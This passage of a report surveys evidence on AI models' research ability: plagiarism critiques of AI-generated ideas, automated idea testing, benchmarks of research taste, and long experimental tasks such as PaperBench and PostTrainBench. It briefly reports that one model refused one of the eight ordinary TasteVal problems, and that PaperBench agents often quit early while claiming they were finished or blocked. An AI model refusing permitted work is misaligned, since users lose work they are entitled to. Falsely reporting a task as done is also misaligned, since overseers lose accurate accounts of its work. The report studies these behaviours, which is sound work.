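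Some of the model's ideas may not have been novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Forty came from the Stanford team's system or a slightly cheaper version of it, and the other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers. The experts judged that 18 of the 50 either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents.

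Two of the four AI ideas that the Stanford team had published as examples were among the confirmed cases. One, about measuring a model's uncertainty, proposed building a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had described the same structure, calling it a weighted adjacency matrix, and every other part of the proposal matched something in that paper. In the 2024 study, the proposal had received an overall score of 6, well above the average for either human or AI ideas.

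The system had a filter against copying, in which the model searched for similar papers and compared them with each proposal, and it removed about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of filter on proposals they had deliberately copied from known papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 51% of them. When they gave it the source paper, it recognised 89%, so the main difficulty was finding that paper.

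The critique's biggest weakness is that nobody did the same search on human proposals. Researchers also reinvent old methods, and experts told to assume plagiarism may find it more readily. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' similarity score by two points or more. The 24% figure therefore shows that a good deal of the model's output was not new, but it doesn't show that the output was less original than human proposals.

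The execution study provides some indirect support for Gupta and Pruthi. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point when a second group of reviewers spent longer on each idea, while the human ideas' scores didn't fall. These reviewers may have found earlier work by searching better, but they may also have rated an idea as less original once they knew it didn't work. But copying doesn't explain the fall in effectiveness well, because a method taken from a published paper has usually worked at least once.

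Another objection is that the experts didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs during the study, and on average the writers placed their idea only in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The AI ideas were the best the model could find among about 200 per topic. This difference weakens the claim that the model was more original than experts, which is one reason the team also planned to compare the AI ideas with papers later accepted at a conference. But it makes the result after execution look worse for the model, because its most promising ideas did no better than fairly ordinary human ones.

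The rule against changing an idea may also have hurt both groups. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. In one of their examples, a team wanted to train a system to turn tables into written text using only a few hundred examples. The system could learn to copy words from so little data but not to write, so the team kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a model that could already write. The Stanford rules would probably not have allowed that change. The second study therefore measured the quality of first versions of ideas and left out the judgement during a project that often turns a mediocre idea into a good one. If AI proposals need more repair than human ones, the rule would have hurt the AI group more.

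The two studies also cover a narrow area. A few hours of paid access to a model can be enough to test a new prompt, but not to test the large choices of research direction that matter most in forecasts. The execution study cautions that its findings may not carry over to projects with complex models or large-scale training. There is no obvious reason to expect the AI ideas to look better in such projects, but these studies provide no evidence that they would look worse.

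Finally, all the AI ideas came from one mid-2024 model working in a fairly simple system. The finding that experts overrate untested ideas will probably hold for longer than the scores themselves, because it depends on the experts as much as on the model. The 2024 figures can't show how far ratings of a 2026 model's ideas would fall after the experiments.

### Testing ideas by the hundred

Hiring people for 100 hours per idea is too slow to give a model regular feedback. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with a program in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The program takes a batch of ideas in plain language, has a language model write the code changes for each, runs the experiments in parallel and returns the scores. The models were from 2025, mainly Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

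The team used two problems, each with a clear metric. In one, the model had to improve a program that trains a small language model from scratch, so that the small model reached a given level of performance sooner. In the other, it had to improve GRPO, a common method of training a model by rewarding good answers, so that a small model solved more mathematics problems after a fixed training time.

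When Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the mathematics problem and 90% on the other problem. These figures fell to 42% and 78% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor match between the model that generates an idea and the one that codes it. A valid result means only that the experiment produced a score, and the code may not have tested the idea faithfully.

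The team then let the models learn from the results through evolutionary search, a method that keeps the best candidates of each round and makes variations on them. After a first batch of new ideas, each round included some that built on earlier successes and some meant to be different. The search ran for up to ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each.

| Problem | Starting program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
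|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved after training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search did slightly better than the human result for mathematics, which is the best by any student in a Stanford graduate course that assigned the same problem. On training speed, it did much worse than the top entry on a public leaderboard. That comparison is a little unfair, because during the search the models were trying to get the best performance from 25 minutes of training rather than finish as quickly as possible.

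Claude 4.5 Sonnet got the winning result in mathematics with a fairly uninventive approach. It found that a simpler version of the training method worked better in this setup, then tuned the settings carefully. It reached its best result by the second round, and neither it nor GPT-5 improved much after the early rounds. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Its best program for the other problem combined several changes to the model's design with tuned settings.

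Si and colleagues did not assess whether the ideas were new. They noticed that several resembled papers released in the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. They take this to suggest that models could contribute to research at the frontier. It is weaker evidence on whether models can come up with ideas before people do, and the plagiarism critique is a reason to search carefully for older sources as well.

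While the team was setting up the training-speed task, models several times changed the attention step in a way that leaked future tokens, the same kind of error as the indexing bug in the attention project. An automatic search builds on whatever scores best, even if the score is suspicious, so the team had to write a check that produced one token at a time.

This kind of search needs little research taste because it tests ideas before choosing among them, but it is practical only when experiments are this short. The team also didn't check whether its best ideas would work on larger models or other data.

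The team's other experiment came closer to teaching taste by using the results to retrain a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. The essay discussed earlier argued that taste is hard to train because outcomes are few and slow. Here they were plentiful and fast, because each round on the training-speed problem tested 128 ideas at once on 1,024 chips.

The average score of the model's ideas rose during training, going from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem. But an idea whose code failed counted as zero, so the average could rise just because more of the code worked. The best idea in each round did not clearly improve. The model also came to think for less time before answering, probably because the ideas it thought about longest were the most likely to fail when coded.

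On the training-speed problem, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer thinking and penalising ideas that were too similar, but saw no clear gains in early trials. The model had learned to propose safe ideas, which is useful when most experiments fail, but not to find better ones.

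## Tests of whether models can tell good ideas from bad

The experts in the Stanford studies could tell little from a proposal alone about whether the idea would work. A model that predicted this better would help a laboratory with more proposals than it can test. Researchers have built tests for this since 2025, but they disagree about what counts as the right answer. Some tests check a model's judgement against experimental results, and some against the preferences of experts. Others compare the model's own ideas with what researchers later published. The choice matters because the same model can do about as well as the best experts on one test and little better than chance on another.

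### Predicting which idea works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict which of two research ideas with the same goal will do better in experiments. Each pair of ideas came from a single conference paper, which reported results for both on at least three benchmarks. The models had to pick the winner, defined as the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks, without seeing the results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea dated from after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

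GPT-4.1 named the winner in 51.9% of the pairs when it had a tool for searching earlier papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help. Wen and colleagues suspect that the examples of reasoning, which GPT-4.1 itself had written, were too poor to learn from.

For the human comparison, the team recruited 25 NLP researchers. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs in their own speciality, and the majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after scoring would have given 27 correct answers (60%). The trained system got 29 right (64.4%). With 45 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experts may be somewhat better than chance. The system also did about 13 points worse on these pairs than on the full set, so they were harder than most.

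The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

The scoring was stricter for the models. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the right winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that chose arbitrarily but consistently would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than guessing, but a score of 51.9% could also come from a model that has some ability to pick the better idea but often changes its answer when the order is reversed.

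A small model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. The trained model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that also explained its choices reached 71.4%.

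The two ideas in these pairs can come from different papers, whose experiments may have used different data or settings, so the idea with the better score may not be the better idea. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem. The main test pairs also cover the same years as the training pairs, which makes them a poor test of foresight. Mule and colleagues therefore added 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later in fields outside language processing, and report that the skill carried over.

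Both studies weaken the argument that nobody knows how to train taste. Old papers contain thousands of outcomes, and models can learn something from them that applies to newer ideas. But these are all published ideas, so most failures are missing. Published comparisons also often include the researchers' own method, which they have a strong incentive to make win. Wen and colleagues checked that their system did not simply favour newer or longer ideas. It was also 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution study.

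### Choosing experiments with feedback

Researchers usually run a small experiment, look at the result and choose again, rather than choosing once between two descriptions. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data, kept them secret, and used them to test models on this cycle. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, but it cannot write or run code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the engineering. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a type of AI chip.

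Twenty-four experts worked on the same problems with the same coding model and the same limits, at least two to a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem and calculated how much less computing the model needed to do equally well:

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, and $C(s)$ is the number of chip hours each side needed to reach it. The side with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 chip hours and the model reaches that score after 20, then $m=2$, and the model's choices help as much as doubling the chip's speed.

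The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This score is the best evidence so far that a model can choose experiments better than people who know the field. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' attempts cost $9,123.

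Since December 2025, $m$ has doubled about every three months, which means newer models are reaching good solutions much sooner. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

In this report's terms, TasteVal mostly measures in-project judgement and small choices of taste within a project. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and a program scored each attempt quickly and with little noise. The researchers also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5's score relative to experts who had known the scoring method then fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, a drop of that size could be chance.

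The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, a weakness that isn't visible in the average. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. In the attention project, a researcher who doesn't repeat runs might conclude from one lucky result that picking 600 tokens beats picking 500.

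Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search 540 of the models' final solutions for new ideas, and it found none with a component that was missing from the literature. The experts invented nothing either: 72% of their solutions combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. People and models can evidently do well on these problems without inventing anything, so the test is weak evidence about which would do better on problems that require invention.

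### Ranking one's own proposals

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let the models decide what to investigate. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, too recent for much follow-up work to exist. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once on its own and once as a team of several copies. Each time, the model set a passing threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance of passing and ranked the five. Separate copies of two of the models then attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes on one chip for each attempt.

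Three models audited the results. Based on their verdicts and a check for earlier work, 194 of the experiments counted as sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met all three criteria.

The rankings were much less impressive. The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

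Part of the explanation is that the models wrote down the obvious experiments first and then hardly changed the order when ranking them. Kanke had all six models list obvious follow-ups to each paper. Of the experiments written first, 61% were on one of those lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The models ranked the first experiment they wrote at the top 47% of the time.

The models' first choices also passed their thresholds more often than their last choices (47% versus 29%), which suggests that the rankings partly reflected how likely an experiment was to pass. The experiments most likely to pass are often not the most useful. In the attention project, a test of whether the selector saves computation would almost certainly pass. The team would learn more from testing whether it loses rare facts, although that test might fail. In Kanke's study, half of the sound experiments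 that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

The proposals were also fairly good to begin with. If three in five are worthwhile, a random pick is worthwhile 60% of the time, so a ranking has to be quite accurate to show a clear gain over random choice in only 83 sets of five. The models also knew that every experiment would run, and Kanke points out that a model might think harder about a ranking that decided which ones ran.

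Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast using only the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the copy that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

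The study's main weakness is that models made every judgement of quality. Two of the three auditors were also contestants. The auditors also saw the results, and tended to rank an experiment higher if it had passed. No people did the same task, so human researchers might be just as bad at ranking their own proposals.

### What experts prefer

Many research questions have no score to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research, where researchers often have to rely on one another's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence. They also limited how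 often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and chance could explain the scores of all the other models. The models' scores have margins of error of about 10 percentage points. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by combining scores from different people. On the 50 pairs they could check directly, researchers agreed 83% of the time.

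The filtering makes people look more reliable than they usually are. Before the discussions, and across pairs of every confidence level, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% therefore applies to cases that people find clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, people may not share a preference that a model could match.

Some of the models' errors also had little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to find weaknesses in defences that look good on benchmarks. The models focused on how well the proposal answered its question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by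 17 percentage points.

A model that screens proposals also has to reject some. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference back into proposals by removing the results. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The correct answers came from the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers had given the full papers.

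On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones, a gap of 18 points. When instructed to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones, a gap of 16 points. The stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling good plans from bad. GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary prompt, with a gap of 39 points, but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

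The reviewers had seen the results, so their scores might reflect things nobody could tell from a plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results, and the models still approved 65% of the plans the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so there is no measure of how often two would agree. The models do catch gross errors. When the team inserted experiments that did not fit the hypothesis at all, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

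### What the field did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by agents with papers that people later published, which are a record of what those researchers thought worth doing. The agents received the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The papers came from the same areas and were published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution of each proposal and paper. A second model judged which of these features matched, and rare matches counted for more.

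The agents reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which is low because research teams mostly do different things, so reaching 18% of it does not mean anticipating 18% of the year's ideas. In machine learning systems, for example, the papers scored 13.6% against each other, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 2% when it was given a topic. The papers also had an advantage in numbers, since there were 5,188 of them in that area and only 300 proposals in each group. But when Zhong and colleagues matched the number of proposals to the number of papers for two of the models, the scores rose only slightly.

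Agents matched human papers on the problem far more often than on the approach. For example, one 2026 paper dealt with models that are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert from slower memory takes time, so the researchers trained the model to choose recently used experts more often. One agent proposed the same solution to this problem. Another proposed predicting which experts a prompt would need and fetching them early, which the benchmark counts as a miss even though it is a sensible idea.

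In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared models' research ideas with those in published papers. They took 11,683 papers, mostly in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works behind each. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed new research ideas from them. Connecting separate lines of work was the reason for 47–64% of the models' projects, depending on the model, but only 12% of the human papers. Between 23% and 39% of the models' methods mainly combined existing approaches, compared with 5% of the human ones.

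The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers they received, which invites proposals to connect those papers, while the human researchers had no such instructions. A model also assigned all the labels, although it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample. People also combine things when the task calls for it, as most of the experts did in TasteVal.

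Other studies also found that models' ideas resemble one another. Kanke found that 44% of the proposed experiments were on the lists of obvious follow-ups. For one paper, all four larger models, alone and in teams, began with the same check of a proof in the appendix. Kanke also cites *AI research agents narrow scientific exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), which found that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the papers they start from.

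Assigning topics makes the ideas more varied. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of each proposal's content that did not appear in similar proposals. In the area of automated research, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% when it chose its own topics and 63% when it received a topic and could read the other agents' proposals. Human papers scored 88%. Without such steps, a company running thousands of copies of one model would get the same proposal from many of them. But the extra variety brought the agents' proposals hardly any closer to what people published.

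Citations are an easier way to measure what the field valued, because they require no experts. A tester can rank papers by how quickly others cite them, then check whether a model reproduces the ranking from a bare description of each idea. But citations also depend on timing, clear writing and the authors' fame, which a model couldn't find in the description, so even a perfect judge of ideas would score well below 100%.

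### Poor taste or different taste

A low match with human papers could mean that the agents had worse ideas, or good ones that nobody has tried yet. To investigate this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half the documents on each side had a close match on the other, and half had none.

| Average score (0–100) | Papers with a match | AI proposals with a match | Papers without a match | AI proposals without a match |
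|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched AI proposals, those that did not resemble human work, are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers did think these proposals were the least likely to succeed, but gave them nearly the same overall rating as the matched proposals. The clearest result is that reviewers rated both groups of AI proposals below the papers.

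The review also was not as blind as intended. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from an AI, and they may have marked those documents down for it. The papers had another advantage because their authors had already done the work and dropped what failed. Finally, "expected success" is a guess about results made before any experiment, and such guesses were poor in the Stanford studies.

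The individual models' scores are another reason not to equate matching with good taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores but the highest rating of the six, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. A laboratory would also be looking for exceptional proposals, which averages don't show. For example, one reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and thought it was a human paper.

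The blind review is therefore fair evidence that these six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, had weaker ideas on average than published researchers. But it gives little reason to judge a model's taste by how much its ideas differ from the field's, since researchers choose topics partly because of fashion, funding and the equipment they have. A model with better judgement than the field would also propose different ideas, and would score badly on this benchmark until someone ran its experiments.

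### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Test | What counts as right | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The idea that won on more benchmarks | 64.4% (trained system) | 48.9% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Less computing for the same score | 2.3 (Opus 5.5) | 1, by definition |
| Kanke | The auditors' favourite of five experiments | 38% (chance: 20%) | Not measured |
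| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' confident preferences | 60% (Fable 5) | 77% |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' scores for soundness | 74% of unsound plans approved | Not measured |
| Zhong and colleagues | Similarity to the papers of 2026 | 18% of the human level | 100%, by definition |

The sharpest conflict is between TasteVal, where the best model beats the experts, and TASTE, where the best model is well behind them. Newer models explain only part of this. Opus 5.5 came out after TASTE, but Claude Opus 5 was tested on both. It was close to chance on TASTE but about level with the best human attempts on the four TasteVal problems mentioned above (1.12, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.85).

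A more likely explanation is that the tests measure success differently. In TasteVal, a bad guess uses a few hours of computing and the result helps with the next guess, so a model can do well with mediocre first choices if it learns from them. In TASTE, it judges two texts only once. TASTE also scores models on agreement with people, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the ones people preferred lead to better research. The subjects differ too, since the TasteVal problems all have a number to improve and much safety research does not.

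People also do much better in TASTE than in the study by Wen and colleagues, where experts did no better than chance. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. TASTE uses pairs on which somebody felt sure, and the 77% measures agreement with that person. The experts in the other study were given hard pairs and had to predict the result of an experiment.

Kanke's results also conflict less with TasteVal than they first appear to. The models in rTaste ranked their experiments before seeing any results, and models do best on TasteVal at that stage. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, letting them reallocate it after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. This would test taste and in-project judgement together, with a human baseline.

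Even that test would cover only small choices. Kanke's experiments took 45 minutes at most, and Jaffe and Sherburn's problems took 40 hours on a single chip. None of these tests has a right answer for a choice as large as the one between long documents and cleaner data.

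## Benchmarks of long experimental work

In TasteVal, the competing models only chose experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. This works only if the coding model is good at experimental engineering, and in 2024 models were not. The agent that Si and colleagues built that year often skipped steps of the methods it was supposed to test. In benchmarks of long tasks from 2024 and early 2025, agents started faster than people but then stopped improving, so people who kept going overtook them.

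### Agents against people in 2024 and 2025

RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven research-engineering problems. Most come with a scoring function, a program that measures how good the current solution is. According to *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems when both had 32 hours. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so some of the human gain came from having several attempts rather than from working longer on each one.

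*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set a longer task, in which an agent had to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch without looking at the original code. The OpenAI team chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and worked with an author of each to break it down into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. Each requirement checked whether the code was right, whether it ran, or whether the results matched the paper. The score was a weighted average of the passes. A language model graded the attempts because a human expert needed tens of hours for each one, and the model's grades matched human ones fairly well (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

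The agents had up to 12 hours per paper. The best one, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% and the other four models scored less than 10%. All except Claude often quit early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option to quit and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4% but Claude's fell to 16.1%. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the prompts suited each model.

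Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of human work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but gained little after its first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours.

### Why extra hours helped people more

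Starace and colleagues suggest that people's scores rose slowly at first because they were reading and digesting the paper. By contrast, o1 produced a lot of code in its first hour but then failed to work out how to improve it. The models could write sensible multi-step plans, but they didn't carry them out.

Two other figures from the study fit this explanation. o1 scored 43.4% on a version of the benchmark that graded only the code, without running it, compared with 24.4% on the full version. The scripts that agents submitted to reproduce a paper's experiments ran for 5.5 minutes on average, with a limit of 12 hours. Few deep-learning papers have experiments that short, so many agents had probably written the code without doing much of the experimental work.

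The human score is generous because it is the best of three attempts by people who worked on papers they felt confident about and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Four of the attempts also used a faster chip than the agents had. But these advantages don't explain why o1 stopped improving. Replicating a paper takes a good deal of in-project judgement, such as noticing that a result is far from the published one and deciding whether to spend the next three hours on it. Someone who does this well can still make progress in the 30th hour, which o1 apparently could not.

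### A hundred steps at 99%

Long tasks would be hard even for an agent that always knew what to do next. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, the agent makes a mistake at each with probability $q$, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then

$$P=(1-q)^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a probability $P=0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of finishing a 100-step job. It has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, but only a 13% chance with 200. If its reliability rises to 99.9%, it has an even chance at 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely detect that improvement, even though the agent can now finish jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one reason time horizons can grow so fast.

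The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, though, and engineers make mistakes all day and fix most of them. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do any damage, the formula becomes

$$P=\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

The table gives the chance of success for an agent that errs at 1% of steps.

| Mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
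| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Learning to repair mistakes may be easier than learning to avoid them, because many programming errors stop the program and produce an error message.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a run log that shows how an agent repairs a failing experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one chip to train a small model to write Python functions. It started training on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent checked the time, cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The new model failed to load because a file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. It used the remaining time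 for another, slightly larger run. The small model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

Under the simple formula, the first timeout would have ended the project. Here it used up more than half of the budget, though the agent could have caught the mistake early because the progress display estimated the time remaining. The formula with repair does not account for this loss.

It also treats all mistakes as equally easy to notice. Suppose four in five of an agent's mistakes cause a crash and it fixes all of those, but it never notices the rest, such as the silent indexing error in the attention project. This agent succeeds 82% of the time over 100 steps and 14% over 1,000. Better debugging of crashes won't help it. To improve, it has to learn to doubt results that look fine, which requires in-project judgement as much as engineering.

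Real mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong assumption on the first day can spoil everything built on it. But compounding can't fully explain the PaperBench results, because the benchmark gives partial credit and one bad step does not bring the score to zero. Extra hours help an agent only if it uses them to look for mistakes, and o1's flat curve on PaperBench suggests that it repaired very few.

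### The later record

Since then, agents have improved most on the tasks with the clearest instructions. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns the code and checks that the results match. This is easier than PaperBench because the code already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of results in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Saturation means scoring about as high as a test allows, which is often a little below 100% because some questions or answer keys contain errors.

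Anthropic also gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model. The new model must make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

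The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Companies have already tuned their main training programs, so those programs can't be sped up another 52x. Comparisons between models, and between the models and a person, are more informative because the starting code is always the same. However, the results come from a single task, which Anthropic designed and ran on its own models.

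METR's time horizons cover many more tasks. In the figures Anthropic cites, the 50% time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, an increase of about 180-fold in two years.

METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. In May 2026 it called measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to one half, so estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent solves nearly every task in the suite, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. The longer tasks METR added in November should help, but the 16-hour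 figure from the older suite is consistent with a true horizon of either 20 or 60 hours.

### Training a model from start to finish

The log of Claude Opus 4.5 comes from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that leaves more decisions to the agent. The agent gets a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and has to train it to do well on a given test. The agent has ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starting code or data. Rank and colleagues use four small base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, medical advice and creative writing. They compare the results with those of the official versions of the same models, which the developers trained to follow instructions.

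The first results date from March 2026. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) added newer models and its own agent system. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base models and the official versions each agent closed.

| Who trained the models | Average score | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
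| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| The developers' teams | 51.1 | 100% |

The earlier gains are less impressive than they look. The base models score 18.1 when the prompt includes a few worked examples, because much of their trouble is with the format of the answers. Opus 4.6 added only about five points to that baseline. The newest agents score well above it.

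The averages also hide large differences between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 94% on calling software functions correctly, above the official versions' 85%, but only 7.5% on competition mathematics, where the official versions reached 29%. The official teams had thousands of hours of chip time and the agents had ten hours, but the teams had to make one model that was good at everything, while an agent could concentrate on a single test. The figures therefore can't show whether the agents are better or worse engineers than the people, but they do show that agents have improved a great deal on the same task in about a year.

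*TrainExplorer* also gives some evidence about what holds agents back. Agents tended to pick a familiar training method at the start, then adjust its details. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched strategy only 9.5% of the time. Agents also changed several things at once, such as the data and the training settings, so they couldn't tell which change had helped. The new system first lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component per experiment. With both systems running on the same model, GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0 against Claude Code's 31.7, and it switched strategy 37.5% of the time.

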